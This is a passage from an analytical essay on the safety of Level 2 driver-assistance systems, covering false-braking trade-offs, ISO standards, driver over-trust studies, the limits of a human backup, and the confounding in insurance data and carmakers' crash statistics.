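false brakings for the one real hazard. Someone who drives 12,500 miles a year would meet a stopped car once in eight years, but the car would brake for nothing about every two months. If it brakes hard at motorway speed, the driver behind may run into it. Many owners would switch the system off, and then it would protect nobody.

The error rate is low, but harmless objects far outnumber stopped cars. To limit false braking to one instance per real hazard, the software could make only one mistake in 500,000.

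Engineers can reduce false braking by having the car wait for stronger evidence, but it will then miss more real hazards. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the error rate to one in a million but leaves the car recognising only six in ten stopped vehicles. It will brake needlessly once in 200,000 miles, which most owners would accept. It will also miss a stopped vehicle once in 250,000 miles, and then the driver has to brake.

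One owner would see a miss every 20 years, but 100,000 such cars would have 5,000 misses a year. If 99 per cent of drivers brake in time, 50 of those misses end in a crash. If only 90 per cent do, 500 end in a crash. The designer may have assumed 99 per cent when setting the threshold, but the number of crashes depends on how many drivers actually brake in time.

Commercial pressure favours the stricter threshold. Owners will complain to the manufacturer if the car brakes for a bridge, but if they brake for a stopped vehicle in good time, they may never find out that the car had missed it. At Level 2, false braking is also plainly the car's mistake, while the driver is officially responsible for a missed obstacle.

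The safety analysis also gives designers a reason to limit automatic braking. Brewer and colleagues gave level D to braking-system faults that slow a car when neither the driver nor another system has commanded it. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so it has no corresponding level for failing to notice a stopped car when every component is working. Strictly, it doesn't cover braking for a harmless bridge either, if the sensors are working as specified. But the driver's predicament is much the same as in a malfunction, so engineers have used the controllability method for such braking too. If they cannot show that drivers would cope with a mistaken intervention, they may have to limit when or how hard the system can brake, which also reduces what it can do when the obstacle is real.

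Better sensors ease the trade-off. Some newer radars measure an object's height as well as its distance and speed, which helps distinguish a bridge from a car. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can capture an object's shape in the dark. If these sensors cut the error rate in the example from one in 10,000 to one in a million without missing more stopped cars, there would be one false braking for every two real hazards. But with more sensors, the software also has to choose which one to use when their readings conflict.

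Regulators can also limit designers' choices. In 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. The rule as issued set a deadline of September 2029. Cars will have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in tests at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). They must also pass over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking sharply, so a manufacturer can't meet the standard just by making the brakes oversensitive. Auto Innovators objected that the rule would make cars brake earlier than other drivers expect and cause rear-end collisions.

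The rule raises the minimum standard, but it still leaves much of the work of avoiding motorway crashes to the driver. In tests above 50 mph with a stopped vehicle ahead, the driver is already braking, but not hard enough. The tests with a vehicle ahead take place in daylight. Up to 90 mph, the system must apply the brakes when a collision is imminent, but above 62 mph it does not have to prevent the crash. The Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia were travelling at more than 70 mph at night, and a car could pass all these tests and still hit a stopped vehicle in those conditions.

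### Hazards in which nothing has broken

A German report, *Approval strategies for advanced driving assistance systems*, distinguishes between a component failing and a system misinterpreting the situation around it. The second kind of risk has a separate standard, ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers hazards that arise because a system's design or performance falls short even though nothing has broken, an area it calls the safety of the intended functionality. Engineers using the standard look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as a stationary vehicle on a dark motorway, and assess the risk. They then improve the system or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable.

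Designers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver reading messages at Level 2, even if the manual forbids it. Brewer and colleagues had already done this when they rated a hazard for an inattentive driver.

ISO 21448 leaves the choice of remedy to the manufacturer. One company might respond to inattention by adding another warning to the manual, while another might install a camera that watches the driver's eyes or design brakes that depend less on the driver. Both have considered the misuse, but the first has probably changed very little. The strength of the duty depends on how much evidence a company requires of itself before it calls the remaining risk acceptable.

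Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, suggest a stricter test. If a car is safe only when its driver behaves in a particular way, its developers need to establish whether people can behave that way. Using Tesla's Autopilot as an example, Bloomfield and colleagues ask whether an average driver can reasonably be expected to stay vigilant while the system does most of the driving. On this view, the assumption that the driver will be watching needs evidence, just as a claim about a radar's range does.

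European guidance has moved in this direction. L3Pilot's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2021), from a research project on automated driving, has sections on misuse and driver monitoring as well as controllability tests. According to EUCAR's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022), more than 750 people took part in the project's trials, which used 70 vehicles in seven countries. That gives developers far more experience of people in automated cars than a test of 20 drivers could, though taking part in a trial is still different from owning the car and commuting in it for more than a year.

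### The engineers' defence

Engineers can reply that every car relies on its driver, and that this has long worked. If the power steering cuts out, the wheel becomes heavy, but the driver can still turn it. If a tyre bursts, the driver holds the car straight and slows down. Brewer and colleagues themselves assumed an attentive driver when they analysed ordinary steering and brakes, and rated the sudden loss of power assistance level B.

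If engineers refused to rely on drivers at all, they would have to treat every dangerous fault as uncontrollable and build far more parts to level D, many of them with backups. Cars would become more expensive, and some buyers would keep older ones without automatic emergency braking. A lane-centring system that sometimes needs correction may still prevent crashes if it helps a tired driver who would otherwise have drifted off the road. An imperfect system supervised by a driver can be safer than either alone, and ISO 26262 is not wrong in principle to allow this.

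The comparison with power steering is limited, though, because a driver whose power assistance fails is already steering and feels the fault through their hands. A Level 2 driver may not have steered for 20 minutes and would feel nothing when the system failed silently, so they would first have to discover that they needed to steer. The long record of drivers coping with mechanical faults comes almost entirely from people who were already driving when the fault occurred.

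Under ISO 26262, engineers estimate controllability in the concept phase, before they need to have settled the details of the design. They could check the estimate against what happens once the cars are on the road. If a manufacturer has assumed that 99 per cent of drivers will cope with a given failure, its cars could record how often that failure occurs and how often the driver avoids harm. Silent failures are harder to count because the car has to detect afterwards that it missed something, but a driver's sudden braking or swerving would be a good place to start looking.

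## What drivers expect of the car and how they behave

An engineer who estimates that 99 per cent of drivers will cope with a failure assumes that they will both see the danger and know that their car will not deal with it. A driver who sees a stopped car ahead but expects the automation to brake may wait too long before braking.

### How the expectation forms

Carmakers describe a system's limits in the owner's manual, but drivers learn what to expect mainly by driving. Suppose a car brakes for nine stopped vehicles in ten. A driver who has approached five stopped vehicles has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of having seen the car brake every time. The same car has also slowed behind moving traffic thousands of times. The driver may conclude that it has one general ability to detect other vehicles, moving or stopped.

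Sullivan and Flannagan, in *Understanding Lane-Keeping Assist*, found this kind of overgeneralising among 32 drivers in Michigan. Each read excerpts from the owner's manual and then took a 90-minute drive once a week for five weeks. After every drive, they rated their agreement with statements about the car on a five-point scale. Agreement that the adaptive cruise control detects vehicles of all sizes averaged 4.5 and did not fall over the five drives, although the manual clearly stated that the system was limited in detecting small ones.

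The way the car steered also seemed to affect what drivers expected of it. Some drivers had a car that continuously kept itself in the centre of the lane, while the others had one that steered only when it neared the edge. Although the two cruise control systems were similar, drivers of the first car rated its cruise control as more suitable for bends and for meeting stopped vehicles, by roughly a point in each case. Sullivan and Flannagan suspect that feeling the wheel make constant small corrections raised drivers' confidence in the whole car. The two models also differed in size and price, so the steering may not be the explanation, though the higher-rated car was smaller and cheaper.

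Drivers did revise some beliefs. From one week to the next, they became less convinced that the steering system was suitable for roadworks, potholes or roads with cyclists. Drivers can encounter problems like these within a few hours of driving, but they probably won't encounter a stopped car in a fast lane. Sullivan and Flannagan cite earlier research in which drivers forgot the limits they had read about unless they encountered them while driving.

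Experiencing faults does not make every driver more cautious. An article on an LSE blog describes two groups of Autopilot users who had experienced similar problems. One group had learned when problems were likely and had prepared responses, and their trust stayed the same or grew. The other group trusted the system less and found it stressful, but kept using it. The first group's confidence may be justified for the faults they know about, but it could leave them poorly prepared for unfamiliar ones.

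Buyers hear names such as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" before they open the manual, so some of their expectations form before the first drive. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reviewed 59 academic studies of Level 2 systems and found that drivers frequently overestimated how well the systems would handle bad conditions and complicated situations. Drivers generally trusted the systems more as they became familiar with them. According to the review, labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" can also confuse people about what the technology does and what they still have to do themselves.

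### Twenty-one crashes in plain view

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) showed that some drivers will watch the road and still not act, whereas most worries about Level 2 concern drivers who look away. The researchers, all Volvo Cars employees, ran three experiments with 106 drivers on a test track in Sweden. The drivers also worked for Volvo, but none of them developed driving automation or worked as a test driver.

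Each driver sat at the wheel of a self-steering Volvo that followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes of almost faultless driving, the car in front swerved around an object in the lane, either an inflatable dummy car or a full rubbish bag. The drivers could have glimpsed the object on a curve more than ten seconds earlier, but the car in front then hid it until they were about three seconds away.

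| Experiment | Drivers | What the researchers told them | Reminders | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | The car can drive itself, but supervise it | None | None, because the car braked |
| 2 | 16 | A two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's duty | Watch the road | 5 |
| 3, first half | 30 | A half-hour class with videos | Watch the road | 7 |
| 3, second half | 30 | The same class | Watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 |

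In the first experiment, 30 drivers had little guidance. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a stretch, and one looked at the middle of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds. Only one started steering before the car braked by itself. Another was asleep when the obstacle appeared and, when asked afterwards to press the brake, pressed the accelerator.

In the second and third experiments, the car did not brake or warn drivers of the obstacle. The researchers had added reminders to watch the road, and these worked. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers with reminders were looking ahead 93 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in the first experiment. But 21 of the 76 drivers, or 28 per cent, hit the obstacle while looking at it.

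This happened even when drivers had been taught the rules. The class in the third experiment covered almost exactly the situation in the test, with an example in which the car fails to detect an obstacle in the road and the driver has to brake or steer around it. Most drivers attended between a day and two weeks before the test, and 16 of the 60 still crashed. Those 16 most often explained that they had realised too late that they needed to act. A driver who hit the bag in the second experiment had been about to steer, but held back because "I thought the car would steer away from the bag".

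Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch: the driver expects the system to do something it will not do. They compare it to badminton partners who both watch the shuttlecock fall between them because each thinks the other will hit it. To avoid a hazard, the driver has to look at it and also decide to act.

The result would be a serious problem for a designer who was relying on the driver. A malfunction that only 72 per cent of drivers could handle would belong in controllability class C3, and the chance that all 20 drivers in a trial would handle it is only about 1 in 700.

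However, the 28 per cent is not an estimate of how many drivers would crash on a real road. A sample of 76 leaves a statistical range of roughly 19 to 39 per cent, and the artificial setting adds uncertainty. There was no other traffic, two members of the research team were in the car, and the obstacle was a balloon or a bag of rubbish, neither of which is very frightening. Some drivers said that hitting it in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous, and two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. Nobody drove the same course manually, so we cannot tell how many people would have hit the bag in an ordinary car.

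Drivers who had learned about the car's limits in a class also heard language suggesting that it could drive itself. The researchers told participants that the study was about their experience of "autonomous driving", and the most severe warning in the third experiment began with "Autopilot deactivated". Real owners get mixed messages too, though, and they have had months of good journeys rather than half an hour.

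### Seeing the obstacle and waiting

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used the videos of the same 76 drivers to time each driver's actions. They also grouped the drivers by how much they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle, which each driver had rated from 1 to 7 afterwards. Forty-six drivers counted as high-trust, 26 as low-trust and four as in between. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group and made up nearly half of it.

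| Median time before reaching the obstacle | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Shows surprise | 7.6 seconds | 7.3 seconds |
| Puts hands on the wheel, if not already there | 1.2 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Starts to steer | 1.1 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

Both groups reacted visibly to the obstacle at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers started steering 0.8 seconds later. At 70 km/h, the car covers about 16 metres in that time. Of the drivers who crashed, a third never touched the wheel, about half began to steer, and none braked.

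Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay using a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it is about to see and prompts action when the prediction fails. An obstacle grows in the driver's view as the car approaches it, which soon alarms a driver who expects no help. A driver who expects the automation to brake late but firmly can watch the obstacle grow for longer before anything seems wrong, and then has less time to act. The theory fits the timings, but the experiments did not test it against other explanations.

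Drivers gave the trust ratings after they knew how things had turned out, which may have affected their answers. Someone who has just hit a rubbish bag may say "I trusted the car" to make sense of what they did, while someone who swerved in time may decide that they had never trusted it. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association. They cite another follow-up of the experiments, in which 95 per cent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, but those interviews also took place after the event.

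A further follow-up found that 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the half-hour before the obstacle. Reminders may have made them look at the road again without restoring their awareness of what the traffic was doing. Among the high-trust drivers, those who crashed also tended to show surprise later than those who didn't, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

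Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no measurable difference to whether they crashed or how early they began steering. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who didn't have to. These groups are too small to rule out an effect, and the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 16 percentage points in the crash rate to a rise of about 29. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that holding the wheel might help more if the car drifted out of its lane or suddenly steered the wrong way. Drivers also can't hold a phone in a hand that is on the wheel.

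A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found a similar delay in drivers' responses to events such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Drivers took their first evasive action later with the automation on than in manual driving and left themselves less time before a collision, but there was no consistent difference in when they first looked at the hazard. Most drivers responded in anticipation when driving manually, but were more inclined to wait until the danger had developed when using hands-off Level 2.

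### What owners do on public roads

Researchers have put cameras in owners' cars to study everyday driving, rather than the rare emergencies staged on test tracks. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* followed 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing motorways. Immediately after switching on Autopilot, the drivers looked down and towards the centre screen more, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 per cent.

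These drivers changed their behaviour as soon as Autopilot came on, whereas Bainbridge's point about vigilance would lead us to expect attention to fade only after a long uneventful spell. They must already have had a view of what Autopilot would handle, and they acted on it. If so, breaks and shorter trips would not help much.

Other research has associated Autopilot with longer and more frequent glances away from the road. In interviews reported in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, owners describe their own lapses. One admitted getting absorbed in music or a phone call and forgetting to nudge the wheel, until the car beeped and handed back control. Another said of the early days, "I was just not paying attention, and it threw me off".

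It is harder to say how dangerous this is. Drivers look away in ordinary cars too, and more so when the road is easy. In *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, Morando measured glances on real roads and found that they depended on the automation, the light and whether the driver was following another car. Owners choose when to switch on a Level 2 system, and many will choose a quiet motorway. Comparing Autopilot on a quiet motorway with manual driving in a busy town would therefore exaggerate or hide the effect of the automation, depending on what the researchers counted. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* started from the premise that nobody could judge the safety effects of inattention without a proper baseline, and tried to provide one using glances from around 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off.

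Fridman and colleagues at MIT, however, concluded in 2019 that Autopilot users were still watchful in everyday driving. Owners also take back control without being asked, often when nothing critical is happening. Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2020) studied these takeovers in *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving*. The Department for Transport's review found that drivers were less attentive and less aware of the situation with Level 2 than in manual driving, but called the evidence on driver engagement mixed, with some studies finding similar engagement in both.

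These findings are compatible with the test-track crashes. An owner who knows that Autopilot struggles at a certain junction may watch carefully there every day and take over in good time, so a year of recordings will show a watchful driver. The same owner may not know that the car could miss a stationary vehicle at night, and the recordings will probably not include an encounter with one. Most of the San Antonio driver's earlier journeys in his Ford presumably gave no sign of a problem. Everyday recordings are a better guide than track tests to how often people look away, but they reveal little about what people will do in very rare situations.

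Work at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg has also found milder effects than earlier research, though mostly for a different kind of automation. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, ran tests on a track and on public roads and, for Level 3 driving, "could not confirm the presence of severe automation effects" that simulator studies had reported. Nobody crashed when the car issued a takeover request before drivers reached the same kind of obstacle that Victor and colleagues had used.

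Her results count against the idea that automation simply weakens people's ability to drive. They fit the expectation account well, because drivers who get a clear request know that they must handle the hazard themselves. The results are not reassuring about Level 2, where the car may never make the request.

### Changing what drivers expect

In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) of Virginia Tech tested how much improved training can help. They modified an Infiniti so that they could make its steering system more or less capable. They then trained 96 drivers to expect either a more or a less capable system, so some heard an accurate description and others heard one that overstated or understated what the system could do.

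The participants drove first on public roads and then on a closed track, where they sometimes had to text or watch a video. Halfway through the track session, either the car began to leave its lane or a slow vehicle suddenly came into view ahead.

On the public road, a short briefing that raised drivers' expectations of the car made them more likely to take their hands off the wheel, regardless of what the car could actually do. But neither the briefing nor the car's true capability affected how quickly drivers responded to the surprise appearance of the slow vehicle. Several drivers in every group let the cruise control slow the car instead of braking.

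Training therefore seems to change people's habits in routine driving more readily than what they do in an emergency. This fits the results of Victor and colleagues, whose drivers took a class on the very hazard they later hit. Training can still help, because someone who is holding the wheel and watching the road has at least a chance to respond. The crash rate in the Volvo tests might also have been even higher without the class, but the tests can't settle this because they had no untrained group whose car also failed to brake.

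The surprise had a clearer effect than the training. Afterwards, drivers in all groups of the Virginia Tech study held the wheel more, watched the road more and became less absorbed in texting and videos. Yet the trust they reported did not fall significantly, and it rose over the session as a whole. Russell and colleagues would have missed the drivers' greater caution if they had relied on a questionnaire alone.

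This suggests letting new owners experience a failure somewhere safe, for instance by driving at a foam car that the system will not brake for. This might well teach them more than the manual does. But the Virginia Tech team measured behaviour only for the rest of the session, and what drivers learn from one failure may not carry over to a different hazard. In the second Volvo experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the drivers reached the rubbish bag. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing about the drift, and five of the 16 later hit the bag. A software update could also remove a limit that an owner has learned, or add one that the owner doesn't hear about.

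Rules on naming and advertising are cheaper and would reach people who never attend a class, such as someone who borrows the car for a weekend. The Department for Transport's review recommends working with manufacturers on clearer and more accurate marketing. The Virginia Tech results give some reason to expect a benefit, because if a flattering description leads people to take their hands off the wheel, a flattering name may too. But the car's performance would work against a modest name, because owners would still spend hours watching it drive smoothly even if regulators renamed every Level 2 system "steering assistance".

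Dashboard displays could correct drivers' expectations while the car is moving. Carsten (2018) argued that the displays of the time fell short of good practice in many respects and could confuse drivers about what the automation was doing. A better display would presumably help a driver who is unsure whether the system is on, but it may do less for one who is confident but mistaken.

A mental model is a person's working picture of what a system can do. *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving* (Novakazi, 2025) draws on four studies to examine how drivers form one. In an experiment on a public motorway, Novakazi had 16 people try a simulated car with both a Level 2 and a Level 3 mode and compared two display designs. Drivers made mistakes with both designs, including confusing one mode with the other. Novakazi traced many of these mistakes to ideas about automation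 that the drivers already had. The sample was too small to show that the two designs were equally good.

Some designers propose going further and displaying how confident the system is, so that the driver can watch more closely when the figure drops. This could work in heavy rain or where lane markings are faint, because the software can detect that its information is poor. It would not work for an obstacle that the software has not registered. The Ford in Philadelphia registered the stopped car too late to brake for it, and until then a confidence display might have shown a clear road. A reassuring number could even make matters worse if the driver relied on it. Reading the display also means looking away from the road.

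An early prompt to watch the road avoids that last problem if the car uses sound or vibration. Pipkorn and colleagues predicted that a warning before the obstacle would help because drivers would start thinking about the hazard sooner. The later test, in which a timely takeover request eliminated the crashes, is encouraging, but that request also handed back control, which made it clear that the driver had to act. The general reminders in the Volvo tests got people to look ahead but didn't convince them that they might have to steer.

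A prompt should therefore work best when it names a specific risk and makes clear that the car may not handle it. "Roadworks ahead, be ready to brake" is more useful than "pay attention". Cars can give such prompts for hazards that appear on a map or that other vehicles have reported, but a car that broke down two minutes ago may not have been reported yet. Drivers would also learn to ignore the prompts if too many turned out to be unnecessary.

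If high trust is the problem, engineers could try to build a car that people trust less. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers might steer more often and stay more involved if the car's lane keeping were less precise. They also warn that people who trust a system too little may switch it off and lose any safety it provides. Victor and colleagues would rather have carmakers either build a car that does not depend on the driver at all, or keep the driver so obviously in charge, sharing the steering and braking throughout, that the driver would not think of relying on the automation to avoid a stopped car.

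## How much protection a human backup adds

If a driver catches 99 of every 100 failures, the car is a hundred times safer than its software would be alone. This is a good argument for a human backup, because improving the software a hundredfold might take many years. But it holds only if the people actually in the seat when failures happen catch them at that rate.

The calculation is a single multiplication:

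unhandled failures per mile = system failures per mile × probability that the human misses a failure, given that one has occurred

A system failure here means anything that will end badly unless the human acts, including a silent failure. Because of the condition at the end of the formula, the miss rate of alert people would be the right number only if real drivers were equally alert and the car's failures were unrelated to how hard the scene was to interpret.

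The following figures are invented:

| The system fails once in | The human misses | One unhandled failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 1% of failures | 1,000,000 miles |
| 100,000 miles | 10% of failures | 1,000,000 miles |
| 100,000 miles | 20% of failures | 500,000 miles |

The system in the second row goes ten times as far between failures as the one in the first. But its drivers watch less closely and miss ten times the share of failures, so the roads are no safer. If drivers miss 20 per cent of failures, the better system produces twice as many unhandled failures as the worse one.

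If the system fails *k* times less often and the human's miss rate grows by a factor of *g*, the rate of unhandled failures is multiplied by *g*/*k*, so it falls only if *g* is smaller than *k*.

There is a limit to how much driver inattention can increase unhandled failures, because drivers can miss at most 100 per cent of failures. If they miss 1 per cent at first, that share can grow at most a hundredfold, so a system that fails less than a hundredth as often will reduce unhandled failures even if drivers miss every failure. If they already miss 20 per cent, the system only has to fail less than a fifth as often. The risky stage is therefore in between, when the car is reliable enough that people stop watching but not reliable enough to do without them.

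### Scenes that are hard for both

Even if drivers never relaxed, multiplying their average miss rate by the software's could give the wrong answer. In another invented example, 9,000 of 10,000 hazards are easy to see and 1,000 are hard, such as an unlit car on a dark bend. The software misses 10 of the easy ones and 90 of the hard ones, or 1 per cent overall. Drivers miss 1 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones, or 2.9 per cent overall.

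An engineer who multiplied the two averages would expect about three hazards in 10,000 to get past both the car and the driver. But most of the hazards that the software misses are hard ones, and those are the ones that drivers miss too. The expected number is

10 × 0.01 + 90 × 0.20 ≈ 18,

or about six times as many. Nobody in this example is distracted or too trusting. The same darkness simply affects both the camera and the driver's eyes.

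Because people and software have different weaknesses, a driver can be a better backup than their average performance suggests. Radar can confuse a bridge with a stopped car, but a driver can usually tell them apart in daylight. The driver is a weaker backup at night, so it would be a mistake to apply the results of daytime tests to a dark motorway.

### How each layer relaxes because of the other

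Engineers often add a second component in case the first one fails. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004), a political scientist at Stanford, examined what happens when the backup is a person. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that more guards could produce less security, for three reasons.

One reason is common-mode error, in which something added to protect a system creates a way for the whole system to fail. Institutional Investor retells two of his examples: an extra aircraft engine could explode, and an extra guard could be an infiltrator. Another is social shirking, in which guards, unlike pumps, might work less hard because they know about each other. The last is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they believe the backup has made them safe.

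All three have counterparts in a car. The driver can shirk by relying on the automation to monitor the road. Designers can also shirk by relying on the driver, as Uber's did when they added a one-second delay before hard braking. Overcompensation affects the other half of the formula, because someone who sets off tired at midnight, expecting the car to help with the driving, may encounter more of the situations in which the system fails.

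Sagan's argument shows how a backup can backfire, but not how often one does. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. In a reply to Sagan, Bunn pointed out that the argument is a reason to think carefully about the number of guards, but does not show that extra guards would bring no substantial benefit. The same is true of backup drivers, because one who shirks may still catch most failures.

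An experiment with a robot gives an idea of the size of the effect. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. At least half the images showed no defects, and the rest had a scratch, a cracked component or a soldering fault. Some students worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm appeared to have already inspected, with defects marked in red, although the researchers had prepared the marks themselves. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session but left out five defects in the last quarter.

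Students working alone found 4.23 of those five defects on average and so missed about 15 per cent, while students working behind the robot found 3.30 and missed about 34 per cent. Both groups were looking at the same defects, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain the gap.

The students who checked images after the robot were not obviously slacking. They spent as long on each image as the others, uncovered as much of it, and felt just as responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that they kept searching but paid less attention to what they saw. This resembles the behaviour of the Volvo test-track drivers who hit an obstacle while looking straight at it, although those drivers may have recognised it and waited for the car to act.

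We can use the students' results to compare the formula's answer with the naive one. The robot missed 5 of 96 defects. If the students backing it up had been as good as those working alone, as the naive calculation assumes, about 0.8 defects would have got past both. The actual figure was 1.7, more than twice as many. Still, as long as the students left the robot's correct marks in place, the pair did much better than the robot alone or the students working alone, who missed about a fifth of all defects, or roughly 19 out of 96.

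I would not put much weight on the exact figures. The groups were small, and the difference appears to be statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the robot could not have made people more careful. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people packed gift bags alone or alongside a partner, and having a robot partner did not measurably affect their performance. On the other hand, students who know that researchers are recording their work may try harder than a driver on the way home.

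People may relax more as their partner improves, which matters more for cars. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a paper on pairs of human inspectors, reviews some evidence for this. The earlier experiments it describes did not find shirking behind a moderately reliable partner, and a poor partner could even make people work harder. Shirking is more likely behind a partner who performs well. If drivers behave the same way, they will stay attentive in a car that makes frequent mistakes and become less effective as a backup as engineers remove those mistakes.

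Experiments on automation suggest the same. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that supports the "lumberjack hypothesis" (taller trees fall harder). When automation did more of the task, people and machine together generally performed better while it worked, but people performed worse when it failed and they had to take over.

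Nine of the 18 experiments measured people's performance after the automation failed, and five found worse performance with more automation. The decline was steepest when the automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing what to do about it. A Level 2 car is past that point, because it decides when to steer and brake. Lu and colleagues mention the argument that intermediate automation, which a person has to monitor, may be more hazardous than the highest levels.

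We cannot use the meta-analysis to estimate how fast the miss rate grows as a car improves. It only ranked conditions as better or worse, and those conditions differed in how much of the task the automation did, not in how rarely it failed. Most participants were students doing simulated tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study people operating complex plants, doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complicated real work, so for cars we need evidence from the road.

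### What insurance claims and police reports show

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), have compared cars with Level 2 systems to similar cars without them. Both studied Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. The cars without Level 2 often had automatic emergency braking and other safety features, so the researchers could ask what Level 2 added.

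In HLDI's analysis of insurance claims, safety features seemed to reduce claims. Automotive Fleet reports that Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic braking had 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles, and that adding ProPILOT Assist, a Level 2 system, brought no further benefit. eDriving reports that the reduction for BMWs and Minis was 13 per cent with warnings and automatic braking, and 25 per cent for cars that also had adaptive cruise control. BMW's Level 2 system, Driving Assistant Plus, brought no statistically significant further reduction.

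However, HLDI could not tell which roads the crashes had happened on. According to Automotive Dive, HLDI's figures mixed motorway crashes, which a Level 2 system might prevent, with low-speed crashes on residential streets, where the system would probably have been off. A benefit on motorways might therefore not have shown up in the overall figures.

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore used police reports as well. In *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), she calculated how many rear-end and lane-departure crashes the cars had per mile on motorways and similar roads. BMWs with the Level 2 system did not have significantly fewer of these crashes than BMWs with lane departure prevention alone. Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist did have fewer, which seemed to favour Nissan's system.

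But Cicchino found that the Rogues with ProPILOT Assist also had fewer crashes on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely use the system. The system is unlikely to explain that difference. The cars probably differed in some other way, perhaps because their buyers were more careful drivers, so the motorway result may not be due to ProPILOT Assist either. In an earlier bulletin, HLDI took early evidence as a sign that the system was preventing crashes, but called for more research.

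IIHS (2024) concluded that partial automation was "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That may be a little too strong a conclusion from a study that found no clear effect. The comparison covers all driving in equipped cars, including miles with the system off. If owners used the system for a fifth of their motorway miles and it cut crashes by a quarter during those miles, the motorway crash rate would fall by only 5 per cent, which would be hard to detect. The cars in the study are also fairly old, and newer systems may be better.

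Including the miles driven with the system off is also a strength, because owners cannot distort the result by using the system only when driving is easy. Based on the formula, one possible explanation for the lack of a clear benefit is that smoother steering and safer following distances prevent some crashes while less watchful drivers cause others. But automatic braking may already prevent most of the crashes that Level 2 could prevent, and the claims data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

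### Carmakers' own safety figures

Carmakers have data that IIHS lacks, including records of when their systems are on. In April 2026, GM said its customers had driven a billion hands-free miles with Super Cruise, its Level 2 system. TechStory reported that GM had earlier claimed more than 700 million hands-free miles without a crash attributed to the system.

The claim that no crashes were attributed to Super Cruise in 700 million miles can hardly mean that no car crashed while the system was on. Slides published by NHTSA (2022) give a general rate of 0.2 police-reported crashes per 100,000 miles, which would mean about 1,400 crashes over that distance. Even if motorways were five times safer than the average road, there would be 280. According to TechStory, GM's explanation was that the system had not been found to be at fault.

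If a Super Cruise car failed to brake for a stopped vehicle while its driver was looking at a phone, GM could attribute the crash to the driver. A count of crashes attributed to the system could therefore leave out those in which both the system and the driver failed.

A count of all crashes would be more useful, but it needs a very large number of miles. In one early study in the NHTSA slides, cars sent no automatic crash notifications in 1.7 million miles with Super Cruise on. That result is still statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one crash in about 570,000 miles. The comparison cars also sent no notifications during their motorway driving, so the study could not show that either group was safer.

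Road type can make even large numbers misleading, because people use these systems mostly on motorways, which have no junctions and few pedestrians. In a later study of Super Cruise published by NHTSA, 94 per cent of about 2.8 million miles with the system on were on motorways. GM reported nearly half a billion miles in 7.1 million hours over the past year, an average of close to 70 mph, which also suggests mostly motorway driving.

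To see how much this could matter, imagine that motorways have one crash per million miles and other roads have four, and that the system makes no difference on either. These are invented rates. If 94 per cent of the miles with the system on are on motorways, but only 25 per cent of those with it off are, the overall rates are:

- system on: 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 4 = 1.18 crashes per million miles
- system off: 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.25 crashes per million miles.

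A carmaker could truthfully report 64 per cent fewer crashes per mile with a system that had prevented none. If the system made driving 50 per cent more dangerous on both kinds of road, the figure would still be 46 per cent fewer. Researchers call this confounding, because the kind of road affects both whether the system is on and how likely a crash is. Weather, traffic and the age of the car can also confound the comparison.

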